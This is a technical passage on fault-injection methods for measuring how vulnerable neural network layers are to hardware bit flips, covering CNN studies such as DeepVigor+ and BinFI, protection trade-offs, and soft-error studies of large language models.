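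Even with these shortcuts, ResNet-34 would have needed about 18.5 days of computing, so Ahmadilivani and colleagues analysed only a sample of its neurons. They chose 10% of the channels in each layer at random, and in each chosen channel they analysed a number of neurons equal to the base-2 logarithm of the channel's size. In a layer with 64 channels of 56×56 activations, that is about 81 of 200,704 neurons. Sampling cut the total time for ResNet-34 to 46 minutes.

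They combined each layer's activation and weight factors into one by averaging them in proportion to how many activations and weights the layer has. The factor for a whole network is the unweighted average over its layers, so small layers count as much as large ones. To estimate the chance that a random fault changes the output, an engineer would have to weight the layers by size or by MACs instead.

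### What the error below 1% covers

Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested DeepVigor+ on VGG-11, VGG-16, two versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, all in FP32. They compared its factors for weight channels with the results of exhaustive injection, which flipped every bit of every weight in a random 15% of the channels, on the same 100 images. The average absolute error was between 0.82 and 0.98 percentage points.

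Ahmadilivani and colleagues did not check the activation factors against fault injection in this way. They compared the sampled analysis of activations only with the complete DeepVigor+ analysis, which shares the same approximations. Over 50 repeats, the sampled layer factors were on average within 0.06 points of the complete ones, though the worst error for a layer of MobileNetV2 was 1.25 points. Sampling therefore adds little error on average, but the evidence for the accuracy of the activation analysis itself comes from the earlier tests of DeepVigor, which used finer thresholds and a different fault location.

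An error just under one point is large relative to the quantity being measured, as with TreeFI's one-point target. DeepVigor+ gives whole-network vulnerability factors from 1.19% for VGG-16 to 2.76% for MobileNetV2, so guessing 2% for all six networks would be off by at most 0.81 points. Individual channels and layers probably vary more than whole networks do, but the comparison shows that an error below 1% is weak evidence that a method ranks them correctly.

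Whether DeepVigor+ ranks the layers correctly depends on the kind of estimation error it makes. If it overestimated every layer's vulnerability by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. One of its approximations can only overestimate vulnerability, because it counts all errors above 1,024 as harmful and some of them aren't. The published results give only the average size of the estimation errors, without their direction or a rank correlation, so they aren't enough to determine whether the ranking is correct.

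For activations and weights together, DeepVigor+ needed 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer simulations than the data-aware statistical plan described earlier. It needed 8.7 to 20.5 times fewer for activations alone, and 59 to 96 times fewer for weights alone, since one search covers a whole channel. Ahmadilivani and colleagues acknowledge that DeepVigor+ has a larger error than the statistical plan, so these ratios don't compare the two methods at equal accuracy.

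TreeFI, the newer sampling method from Bires and colleagues, was measured against the same data-aware plan. On average, it saved more than DeepVigor+ for activations but much less for weights, at 11.2 times. The two methods were tested on different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that sampling is now more efficient for activations and DeepVigor+ for weights.

### Where a larger error can do less harm

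Having several competing classes doesn't break the assumption by itself. If the network's outputs changed linearly with the error, so would the top class's lead over each rival. Each rival could then overtake the top class at only one error value, so the errors that keep the top class in the lead would form one unbroken range around zero. This holds for any number of classes, as long as the engineer scores by the golden-run rule. Under the label rule, a growing error could turn a wrong answer into the right one and then into another wrong one.

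Rectifiers and pooling bend those lines, and a lead can then shrink and grow again. Chen and colleagues give the example of an error $x$ that reaches the output by two paths:

$$EP(x) = 2\max(x-1,0) - \max(x,0)$$

An error of 2 has no effect, because the paths cancel, but an error of 0.5 changes the output by −0.5. If BinFI tried the error of 2 first, it would classify all smaller errors as harmless. Skip connections also give errors more than one path. Chen and colleagues argue that such reversals mostly affect small errors, which rarely change the class, but none of their eight models had skip connections. The ResNets tested with DeepVigor+ do, and their errors were no larger than those of the VGG networks, except in one ResNet, where they were slightly larger.

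Normalization caused the clearest failure. Local response normalization, which the original AlexNet uses, divides each activation by an amount that depends on its neighbours, so a larger error can produce a smaller output. On AlexNet with this step, BinFI found 98.8% of the critical bits, but only 76.4% of the bits it marked as critical were correct, so it would overstate the number of critical bits by about 29%. If only some layers feed into such a step, this overcount could change how the layers rank. Layer normalization, which most transformers use, also rescales values according to their neighbours, so thresholds need a separate test in networks that use it.

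The Swish activation function, a curve that dips slightly below zero before it rises, reduced BinFI's accuracy less. In a small network that used Swish, BinFI found 98.9% of the critical bits with 97.3% precision.

An activation can tolerate a large positive error and only a small negative one, so BinFI and DeepVigor search the two directions separately. In floating point, this also avoids a mistake: a search that mixed zeros and ones would find a harmless high bit and wrongly treat the bits below it as harmless. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) reports a peak in errors at bit 26 of one layer's FP32 weights, four places below the highest exponent bit. A likely reason is that small weights already have ones in the three positions between, so flipping those bits shrinks the weight, while flipping a 0 at bit 26 multiplies it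 by 256. BinFI's published bit counts are all multiples of 31, so its tests seem to have covered 31 bits per value and left out the sign bit.

The limit is hardest to find when several values are wrong at once. With two corrupted activations, it is a curve that depends on both errors, so no single threshold describes it. Weight faults commonly cause this kind of error. In the CERN network described earlier, BinFI missed about 8% of the sensitive weight bits, compared with under 1% of the critical activation bits in its original tests. DeepVigor+ avoids the problem for weights only by treating the error as equal across the channel.

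How much the exact threshold matters depends on the number format. In unclamped FP32, most harmful flips produce errors so large that they cross any plausible threshold, so its value hardly affects the factor. This probably also explains why DeepVigor+'s results barely changed between eight batches of 100 images. With INT8 or clamped activations, more errors fall near the thresholds, which are close to zero on images with small margins. *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing images by the model's confidence changed the failure rates of vision transformers by a factor of up to ten. One random batch may be enough to estimate an average in FP32, but it is a weak basis for thresholds in general.

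The same 2026 paper applies half of the idea to systolic arrays, which are grids of arithmetic units that pass values to their neighbours. It calculates the error that a register fault causes in a layer's output without simulating each clock cycle. In VGG-19, the least vulnerable grid size ranged from 32×32 to 256×256, depending on the layer. But the campaign had a margin of error of five percentage points, which is wide for rates of a few percent.

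Measured thresholds could also improve sampling. TreeFI's risk score is in effect a guessed threshold, set at about ten times a layer's largest normal value. An engineer could make this guess more accurate by measuring the thresholds of a few neurons in each layer.

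## Turning measurements into a ranking of layers

An engineer can rank the layers by multiplying each layer's propagation probability by its share of the network's MACs. Suppose an engineer injects 10,000 faults into each layer of a three-layer network, using a new random image for every injection. The engineer multiplies each layer's mismatch rate, which estimates its propagation probability, by its share of the MACs to get its vulnerability. Dividing that by the three layers' total of 0.0056 gives the layer's share of the total vulnerability.

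| Layer | Share of MACs | Mismatches | Propagation probability | Vulnerability | Share of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.0030 | 53.6% |
| B | 10% | 200 | 2.0% | 0.0020 | 35.7% |
| C | 30% | 20 | 0.2% | 0.0006 | 10.7% |

Layer B ranks first by propagation probability, and layer A ranks first by vulnerability. Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. Propagation probability helps the system decide whether to run an image again after a hardware check reports an error in layer B. Vulnerability shows which layer wrong outputs are most likely to come from.

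### When two layers are tied

At 99% confidence, with each margin scaled by the layer's MAC share, the vulnerability is 0.0030 ± 0.0011 for layer A, 0.0020 ± 0.0004 for layer B and 0.0006 ± 0.0003 for layer C. The ranges for A and B overlap, but overlap alone is a crude test, because two ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference between the layers is clear. It is better to calculate the margin of the difference itself:

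$$t\sqrt{\frac{O_A^2\,P_A(1-P_A)}{n_A}+\frac{O_B^2\,P_B(1-P_B)}{n_B}}$$

Here $O$ is a layer's MAC share, $P$ its propagation probability and $n$ its number of injections. The margin is 0.00115, larger than the 0.0010 difference between A and B, so the engineer should report A and B as tied for first and C as third. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.0009, and A would rank first alone. The engineer should therefore choose the confidence level before looking at the results. The higher confidence level is safer for a network with dozens of layers, where some pairs will differ by chance.

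Most of the uncertainty comes from layer A. Increasing its injections from 10,000 to about 38,000, without adding any to layer B, would separate the two layers about nine times out of ten.

Ties are harder to report in a long ranking, because layer A might be tied with B, and B with C, even though A is clearly ahead of C. One solution is to give each layer a range of ranks, which here would be 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C. If many injections share an image, the engineer can draw a new set of images at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the ranking. Doing this a thousand times shows how much each layer's rank varies.

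### Adding up feature maps

A layer's vulnerability is the sum of the vulnerabilities of its feature maps. A standard convolutional layer does the same number of MACs for each feature map, so the layer's propagation probability is the unweighted average of its feature maps' propagation probabilities.

That average can hide a few critical feature maps. Suppose layer B has 100 feature maps, of which 96 have a propagation probability of 1% and four have 26%. The average is still 2%, but the four maps account for 52% of the layer's vulnerability and 18.6% of the whole network's. Computing those four maps twice would add only 0.4% to the network's MACs. If every map in the layer had a probability of 2%, an engineer would have to duplicate 52 of them to protect against the same number of errors.

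A layer campaign can find these feature maps without extra injections if the injector records where each fault landed. With 10,000 injections, each map in layer B gets about 100, which would give about 26 mismatches in each critical map and one in each of the others. These counts are enough to identify the critical maps but not to rank the others.

Averages are even less useful if the goal is to limit the worst case, because one bad channel is enough to miss the target, however safe the rest of its layer is. *FAT* (2020) simulated defects that leave a whole channel stuck at one value, sorted the channels by their effect on accuracy, and computed the worst ones three times so that a majority vote could correct an error. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 13.84% in one small network required triplicating 278 channels after ordinary training, but only two after training that included simulated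 faults.

### Coverage and overhead

An engineer can use the ranking to choose which feature maps or layers to duplicate. The system computes these twice, compares the results, and repeats the computation if they differ. Coverage is the share of the network's vulnerability in the duplicated parts, and overhead is the extra computation, usually given as a share of the network's MACs.

If overhead and origination vulnerability are both proportional to MACs, duplicating component $i$ gives coverage of $O_iP_i/V_{net}$ at a cost of $O_i$. The coverage per unit of cost is then

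$$\frac{O_iP_i/V_{net}}{O_i}=\frac{P_i}{V_{net}}$$

The MAC share cancels, and $V_{net}$ is the same for every component, so protecting the components with the highest propagation probability gives the most coverage for a given overhead. The layer with the highest total vulnerability is not necessarily the best one to protect first.

| Layers duplicated | Coverage | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10.7% | 30% |
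| B | 35.7% | 10% |
| B and C | 46.4% | 40% |
| A | 53.6% | 60% |
| A and B | 89.3% | 70% |

Choosing layers by coverage per MAC can give less total coverage within a fixed budget, because each layer must be protected in full or not at all. Layer B gives four times as much coverage per MAC as layer A, but with a limit of 60% overhead, choosing B first leaves no room for A. Protecting B and C covers only 46.4%, while protecting A alone would cover 53.6%.

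This is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. *Silent Blindness* (2026), a study of malware detectors built into hardware, describes a simple rule for solving it. The rule adds the items with the most value per unit of weight, then compares the result with the best single item and keeps the better option. Because the layers' shares add up, this rule always achieves at least half of the best possible coverage. A network with 20 layers has only about a million possible combinations, so a program can also check them all.

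### When cost is not proportional to MACs

Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, in *Selective Hardening of CNNs based on Layer Vulnerability Estimation*, used running time instead of MACs to estimate both the chance that a fault hits a layer and the overhead of duplicating that layer. One of their test networks steers a car, and they counted an output as usable if the steering angle was off by less than 5°. When the last layer produced a wrong value, the output was unusable 92% of the time, compared with 19% to 27% for the three convolutional layers.

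The last layer ranks first of five by propagation probability but fourth by vulnerability. It runs for only 0.15 milliseconds, while each convolutional layer takes about 80, so it accounts for only about 0.25% of the network's total vulnerability. However, duplicating it adds almost no running time.

Comparing the copies also takes time. In another very short layer of the same network, the check took 0.39 milliseconds and the layer itself took 0.16, so protecting it takes about three and a half times its running time. For a convolutional layer, the check adds less than 1%.

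Bolchini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for the best trade-offs between running time and usable outputs in four networks. They compared the results with a rule that sorts the layers by failure probability and duplicates them in that order. The rule's solutions were among the best trade-offs or very close to them, as expected if the MAC shares cancel. The search took about a minute and the rule about a second.

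The overhead of protecting a layer's stored weights from faults depends on how much memory they occupy. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in one layer at a time, ranked the layers by lost accuracy, and added error-correcting codes to the most fragile ones first. In every network they studied, the fragile layers were a few early or narrow ones with few weights, so protecting them added little overhead. Protecting layers that hold 24.8% of ResNet-18's weights kept accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of the bits were wrong. Protecting the next 8% of the weights as well brought no gain. They use "coverage" to mean the share of weights protected, which is closer to what others call overhead.

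Coverage also assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet with one wrong bit in every 10,000, or about 69,000 in its weights (*Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, 2024). Without range checks on the unprotected channels, the network held up well only when they duplicated every channel. With even 5% of the weights unprotected, about 3,500 wrong bits would remain. With range checks, duplicating 15% of the channels was enough to tolerate error rates several orders of magnitude higher than the original networks could.

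### How concentrated vulnerability is

Mahmoud and colleagues found that, on average, less than a third of a network's feature maps accounted for more than 76% of its vulnerability. In ResNet50, the vulnerable maps were spread across many layers, which is an argument for duplicating individual maps instead of whole layers.

One study sorted the feature maps by vulnerability and duplicated them in that order. Covering 90% of errors took 29% more MACs in SqueezeNet and 62% more on average. MobileNet reached nearly 98% coverage with 64% more MACs, and covering the last 2% would have required duplicating the remaining 36% of its MACs.

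These overheads may be higher than necessary, because sorting by total vulnerability favours feature maps that take a lot of computation to duplicate. With thousands of small components, sorting by propagation probability should give the lowest overhead for almost any target, as long as the estimates are accurate. If they aren't, a few chance mismatches could give a feature map with few MACs a high rank.

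Duplicating even the best selection of feature maps may not be the protection method with the lowest overhead. Rerunning images with small margins, described earlier, covered 90% of errors with 17% overhead. Mahmoud and colleagues combined the two methods by duplicating feature maps only for the errors that reruns would miss. The combination covered 99.78% of errors with an average overhead of about 48%, and the overhead for ResNet50 was about 21%.

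MACs are a rough guide to running time. Duplicating the maps slowed ResNet50 by only 4.6% on a small embedded GPU. Across the seven networks, the average slowdown was 1.6% on that GPU and 7.7% on the same device's CPU. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that spare hardware can absorb some of the extra work. However, these timings seem to cover only the duplicated feature maps, while the 21% also includes reruns.

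Mahmoud and colleagues say ResNet50's earlier layers are generally more vulnerable because errors there cascade through the layers that follow. Part of the pattern probably comes from weighting each feature map by its MACs. In the main 3×3 layers, each feature map takes about 1.8 million MACs in the first stage and about 0.23 million in the last. Even if an error in either had the same chance of changing the output, the early map would appear eight times as vulnerable. The late layers have eight times as many maps, so this difference disappears in the layer totals. A chart of individual feature maps can therefore make early layers look more vulnerable than a ranking of whole layers would.

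### Layer rankings in other studies

The newest layer rankings come from *RAPID-DNN*, published in October 2026. It scores each layer by the accuracy lost on 512 images when 1% of that layer's values are corrupted, averaged over seven kinds of fault in both weights and activations.

| Network | Most sensitive layer | Accuracy lost | Next layer | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Second convolution | 57.9 points | First convolution | 36.4 points |
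| ResNet18 | First convolution | 39.3 points | Convolution in the first residual block | 15.9 points |
| SqueezeNet | First convolution | 31.5 points | Convolution in the first module | 24.1 points |
| MobileNetV2 | Convolution in block 2 | 20.4 points | Convolution in block 7 | 18.4 points |
| VGG16 | Last fully connected layer | 18.3 points | Second convolution | 15.1 points |

The results for ResNet18 and SqueezeNet fit the finding that early layers are more vulnerable. In MobileNetV2, the three most sensitive layers are spread from block 2 to block 14 and differ by less than three points.

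The AlexNet result contradicts the 2017 experiments by Li and colleagues, in which a normalization step protected the first two layers. The version of AlexNet in PyTorch's standard model library omits that step, which would explain the reversal if the newer study used that version. The experiments also differ because Li and colleagues injected one fault at a time, while *RAPID-DNN* corrupts thousands of values at once.

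Studies of VGG networks disagree too. In *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020), the first max-pooling layers of VGG16 and VGG19 were the most critical, and the convolutional layers became less critical with each later block. *RAPID-DNN* ranks VGG16's last layer first, but it tested only the 16 layers that have weights, which exclude the pooling layers. Pooling layers would also be missing from a ranking weighted by MACs, because pooling involves no multiplication. A fault in a pooling layer's output may be especially harmful because it occurs after the pooling that could have masked it.

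Ruospo and colleagues found that permanent weight faults were about 50% more likely to be harmful in the convolutional layers of a LeNet-like classifier than in its fully connected layers. They point out that this is the opposite of the usual result for transient faults. In the object detector Tiny YOLO, only the first convolutional layer stood out. They conclude that engineers have to analyse each network separately, and that even an update to the weights could change the results.

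Early layers are also more vulnerable in some transformers. *DRIFT* (2026) injected errors into image generators and found that the first transformer block and the embedding layers were the most sensitive. Embedding layers turn inputs such as a text prompt into numbers, and every block uses their output, so an error there can spread through the whole network. The paper suggests that the later blocks are safer because skip connections carry most of the signal past them. *ALBERTA*, described earlier, instead found that the last layer of an image classifier was the most vulnerable.

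Rankings may also depend on the images used to measure them. *Global Clipper* reports that layer vulnerability stayed consistent across datasets in transformer-based object detectors, but not in convolutional networks. An engineer who moves a convolutional network to a new camera or country should probably measure the ranking again.

No layer position seems to always be the most vulnerable. The first and last layers are the most common candidates, but MobileNetV2 is a clear exception.

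### Errors that change the ranking

A ranking that doesn't account for layer size makes small layers look too important and large layers too safe. In the LeNet-like classifier, for example, the first fully connected layer has 98% of the weights, so most harmful errors from random faults in stored bits would occur there, even though a single fault is more likely to do harm in a convolutional layer.

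When researchers corrupt a fixed share of the values in each layer, as in *RAPID-DNN*, larger layers receive more faults, so their scores already reflect their size. Multiplying by size again would overstate the importance of large layers. *Exploring Winograd Convolution for Cost-effective Neural Network Fault Tolerance* (2023) avoids having to decide whether to weight by size, because it measures the benefit of protection directly. The researchers injected random errors into every operation of VGG19 except those in one layer and recorded how much accuracy improved. Layers with more multiplications receive more errors in such a test, so the result needs no separate weight.

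When a small layer receives few injections, chance can place it too high or too low in the ranking. In the network-wide sample described earlier, the first layer of ResNet-20 received only 27 injections. If a layer's true mismatch rate is 1%, there is about a 76% chance that 27 injections will produce no mismatches, which would put the layer near the bottom of the ranking. A single mismatch could put it near the top. Ruospo and colleagues warn that researchers have often drawn conclusions about individual layers or bits from samples designed for a whole network.

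Choosing components and measuring coverage with the same data makes protection look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 feature maps are equally vulnerable and a campaign finds 1,000 mismatches, or one per map on average. By chance, about 264 maps will have two or more mismatches, and these maps will account for about 632 of the 1,000 mismatches. Duplicating those 264 maps would appear to cover 63% of the vulnerability, but the true coverage is 26%.

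New injections on the same images would correct this error, but not the error from choosing feature maps that matter only for those images. Correcting the second error takes separate images, such as the ones Mahmoud and colleagues held out. Their predicted coverage still applied to those images, so the concentration they found can't be mostly chance.

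## Measuring layers in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, adding each to the text and running the network again to pick the next. Flipping the same bit in the same layer can therefore do more harm during the first token of an answer than during the fiftieth, so an engineer ranking the layers has to decide when to inject faults as well as where. The engineer also has to judge whole texts instead of comparing two class labels, because one changed token can alter everything that follows or merely replace a word with a synonym.

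### Where and when a fault can land

Language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. A layer called the output projection then mixes this result. The feed-forward part widens each token's list of numbers, applies an activation function similar to a rectifier to some or all of them, and narrows the list again in a layer called the down projection. A normalization step before each part rescales the numbers, and a skip connection adds each part's result to its input. After the last block, an output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

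An injector can corrupt activations or weights in any of these layers. It can also corrupt the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. A wrong number in the cache can affect every later token in the conversation, so it lasts longer than most activation faults but not as long as a corrupted weight.

The model first processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache, a stage called prefill. It then produces the answer token by token, which is called decoding. A fault during prefill can corrupt the model's record of the prompt, while a fault during decoding can affect only the rest of the answer.

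Many fault-injection campaigns leave out some layers. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), for example, injected faults only into the matrix multiplications of the attention and feed-forward parts, and kept the embedding, normalization and output layers fault-free. These multiplications make up most of the arithmetic, but such a campaign can't show whether the output layer is the most vulnerable.

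### Scoring a damaged text

Researchers score text in five main ways: whether any token changed, whether the final answer is wrong, how far a benchmark score falls, whether the text is garbled, and how much the loss or perplexity rises. An invented example shows how far the first two can differ. A model is asked how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 12 boxes of 6 and sells 20 pens.

| Run | Output | Any token changed | Final answer wrong | Text damaged |
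|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12 × 6 = 72 pens, and 72 − 20 = 52. | | | |
| Fault 1 | The shop has 72 pens, and 72 − 20 = 52. | Yes | No | No |
| Fault 2 | 12 × 6 = 72 pens, and 72 − 20 = 42. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fault 3 | 12 × 6 = 62 pens, and 72 − 20 = 52. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fault 4 | pens pens pens pens pens 52. | Yes | No | Yes |

Token mismatch is 100%, which overstates the damage because the first fault only changed the wording. Answer mismatch is 25%, which understates it because two of the correct answers come with a false step or nonsense. If faults mostly cause rewordings in one layer and wrong digits in another, the two measures will rank those layers in opposite orders.

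Token mismatch also depends on the length of the answer. Suppose a corrupted weight has a 0.1% chance of changing each token. A 10-token answer then has a 1% chance of containing a change, and a 200-token answer has an 18% chance.

The largest campaigns count SDCs differently. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (January 2026) counts any changed token as an SDC. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as masked if its meaning still matches the right answer. It reports more than 11 million injections across seven models, with SDC rates between 0.92% and 3.03% for single-bit flips in activations. These rates would have been higher if every rewording had counted as an SDC.

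*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that compared how often bit flips changed tokens with how much they lowered the task score. The researchers gave a general-purpose model a translation task and flipped two bits at a time in its router, the component that decides which parts of the network handle each token. The flips changed the router's choices in 78.6% of runs. Of those runs, 47.4% (about 37% of all runs) had at least one changed token. BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by only 2.1%.

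They also separated garbled answers from subtly wrong ones on school maths problems. Faults in weights garbled up to 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for faults in activations. In most tests, the majority of wrong answers were subtle. A simple check for repeated tokens could catch much of the garbled text, but it would miss a plausible calculation with one wrong digit.

All of these comparisons need a repeatable golden run. Sun, Coalson and colleagues, like the other researchers who compared texts, mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Deployed chatbots often choose at random among likely tokens, so two fault-free runs can differ. Fixing the random seed can make the runs repeatable, but a fault that slightly shifts the probabilities may still change a token that greedy decoding would have kept.

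### LLMFI: layers, components and time steps

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, studied how the harm depends on all three. Their injector, LLMFI, uses PyTorch hooks like the tools described earlier, but it also lets the user choose the stage of inference. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, which have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, on 13 tasks: nine multiple-choice or two-choice tests, two maths tests and two coding tests. The models ran in FP16, and each run had one random bit flip in an activation or a weight. They made ten injections per question in each setting and used about 3,000 GPU hours, but they don't report the total number of injections.

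They scored the runs by accuracy. The table gives the percentage points lost on three of the tasks, averaged over the three models. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and HumanEval contains exercises in writing short programs.

| Fault | BoolQ | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, during prefill | 0.90 | 0.83 | 2.25 |
| Weight, during prefill | 1.66 | 1.93 | 4.20 |
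| Activation, during the first token | 4.24 | 1.25 | 3.95 |
| Weight, during the first token | 0.59 | 2.20 | 5.00 |
| Activation, during a later token | 0 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Weight, during a later token | 0 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Faults after the first token don't matter on BoolQ because the first token is the answer. Maths and coding answers are longer, so a corrupted weight has more chances to cause an error. Huang and colleagues argue that an activation fault, by contrast, has no further effect once the current token comes out unchanged. That can't be strictly true, because the corrupted keys and values stay in the cache, but the remaining effect may be small.

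These figures measure propagation, so they make the first token look most vulnerable without accounting for how rarely a fault occurs there. In LLMFI, the first-token stage processes only the last token of the prompt, while prefill processes all of them. With a 500-token prompt, prefill does roughly 500 times as much arithmetic. On BoolQ, activation faults in prefill would then cause about 100 times as much expected damage as those in the first-token stage, even though the drop is smaller for prefill (0.90 points versus 4.24). Weighting time steps by their arithmetic corrects the ranking, just as weighting layers by their MACs does.

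To compare blocks, Huang and colleagues injected activation faults during the first token and kept the component and the bit position fixed. Accuracy was stable when the faults were in the early and middle blocks and lower when they were in the last three or four. Phi's fault-free accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, was 85.20%. Faults in the first 29 blocks lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 points, and faults in the last three lowered it by 4.8 to 5.0, which is less than twice as much. Huang and colleagues explain that the earlier blocks have more layers after them that can correct an error.

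Vulnerability varied more between components than between blocks. In the last block on BoolQ, faults in the down projection lowered scores by 7.2 points in Phi, 10.0 in DeepSeek and 10.4 in Gemma. The up projection was the most resilient, and the attention projections and normalization were in between. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the change in vector size, because the up projection spreads an error over many numbers and the down projection concentrates it in fewer.

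Another explanation fits part of the same result. Sun, Zhu and colleagues proposed that a layer is critical if no activation function or scaling step comes between it and the next linear layer. In these models, the widening step produces two sets of numbers. Only one set, the gate, passes through an activation function, so the rule clearly predicts that faults there are not critical. The network then multiplies the other set by the activation function's output and passes the product to the down projection. Huang and colleagues report the two sets as one component, so their experiment can't show how much the activation function contributes.

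Both groups evaluated how much protecting their chosen layers would help. Huang and colleagues estimated that adding checksums to the layers that output no more numbers than they take in would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss. These layers do about 31% of the matrix arithmetic, so protecting them would prevent nearly three times as much loss as protecting a random selection that does the same amount of arithmetic. Sun, Zhu and colleagues clamped out-of-range values in the layers their rule marked as critical, which cut the SDC rate by 92.92% on average.

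Results for the time step within an answer are less regular. Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 and found that early faults were harder to recover from. On one maths problem, they then injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two. They suggest that these two steps produce the tokens most important to the calculation, such as numbers. A campaign that injects at one random step per answer would mostly miss these steps.

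The cache was more resilient than the weights. Direct faults in the cache lowered ARC accuracy by 0.23 points in DeepSeek and 0.78 in Phi. But the harm varied sharply between neighbouring layers. Phi's accuracy was 82.50% with faults in the cache of layer 8 and 73.33% with faults in that of layer 9. A ranking based on activations alone would not show this difference.

### The instruction-level study of January 2026

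*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* flipped bits in the registers that a GPU's instructions use. These faults can corrupt a memory address or a number partway through a multiplication, so they can also crash the program. The paper tested two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

With one fault per run, 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a changed output, averaged over the models. With eight faults, 85.6% did. Most of the single-fault failures were crashes. The researchers traced 200 silent data corruptions to their causes and found that 89% came from numerical errors, such as a value that jumped from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, and 11% from wrong addresses.

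Each instruction type received 500 injections. Instructions that often compute addresses, such as shifts and logic operations, were the most vulnerable, but models execute them rarely. Floating-point additions and matrix multiplications were among the most resilient, but models execute them constantly, and floating-point instructions caused 59% of all SDCs. Flips in the low bits caused SDCs in under 1% of runs and flips in the highest exponent bit in up to about 24%, which matches the pattern described earlier. Crashes were common at every bit position.

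The researchers also estimated each model's vulnerability by multiplying the failure rate of each instruction type by its share of all executed instructions and adding the results. This is the same calculation as multiplying origination by propagation for layers. The estimates ranked the models in a similar order to direct injection but were too high, by 29.3% for the larger Qwen3 model and by less than 24% for the others. The researchers attribute the gap to dependencies between instructions, but the weighted sum doesn't assume independence when each run has a single fault. The gap more likely comes from instruction types whose failure rates they borrowed from similar types, or from differences in how they sampled the faults.

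For components, they counted how often the output was wrong when a component's own result differed from the golden run.

| Component | Chance that an error there changes the output |
|---|---|
| Output layer | Highest in all six models, above 18% in the smaller Qwen3 |
| Attention and feed-forward parts | About 3% to 6% |
| Normalization | Generally below 2% |

No later layer can mask an error in the output layer, which also does a large share of the arithmetic in small models with large vocabularies. The smaller Qwen3 model represents each token with 1,024 numbers and scores 151,936 possible next tokens, so its output layer needs about 156 million MACs for each new token. The model has 590 million weights, so this is roughly a quarter of the arithmetic during decoding. With the rates in the table, the output layer would account for more than half of the model's vulnerability. In the larger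 Llama3.2 model, the output layer's share of the arithmetic is closer to an eighth.

The layer results come from 5,000 injections per model. Error rates peaked at different layers in each model, including the first layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama3.2, mentioned earlier. In the smaller GPT-2, the most vulnerable layers were 0, 1, 9 and 10, counting from 0. In the larger GPT-2, they were 0 to 2, 13, 21, 23 and 27. Most Qwen3 layers had error rates below 5%, with isolated peaks at layer 18 in the smaller model and layer 24 in the larger.

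Five thousand injections over 28 layers is about 180 per layer, which is too few to trust the smaller peaks. If a layer's true error rate is 5%, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points either way, so two Qwen3 layers measured at 3% and 6% may be equally vulnerable. The Llama peak of nearly 30% is far too high to be due to chance.

The study's comparison of tasks is weaker still. GPT-2's chance of a correct run on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text, fell from 68.6% to below 10% as the number of faults rose to eight. On GSM8K, some models still gave correct results about 60% of the time with eight faults. The researchers conclude that vulnerability depends on the task, but they tested each task on only one question or passage because instruction-level injection is slow. With one example per task, they can't tell whether a difference comes from the difficulty of the task or from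 the example they chose.

### Larger campaigns and mixture-of-experts models

Sun, Coalson and colleagues found the opposite for GSM8K. They ran over 13 million injections, which took about 4,800 GPU hours. Many of their tasks used standard subsets of 100 inputs, and their main models were Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. GSM8K was the most vulnerable task, with an average loss of 3.85% of the fault-free score. Tasks that required generated text lost 3.2% on average, and multiple-choice tasks lost 1.65%. This is better evidence because it uses 100 inputs instead of one.

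Their scores use the label rule, so answers that faults correct offset answers that faults spoil. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even rose noticeably under activation faults.

Step-by-step reasoning made the models more resilient. When an activation fault occurred during the reasoning, the final answer barely changed, because the model could recover from a wrong token before it answered. Token mismatch would count many of these recoveries as failures.

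In mixture-of-experts models, the feed-forward part consists of several parallel networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A weight fault in an unused expert has no effect, so such models should tolerate weight faults better. Huang and colleagues found this when they compared Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE with the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. A weight fault during prefill lowered the ARC score by 0.66 points in the mixture model and 1.38 in the ordinary one. Activation faults did similar harm to both models.

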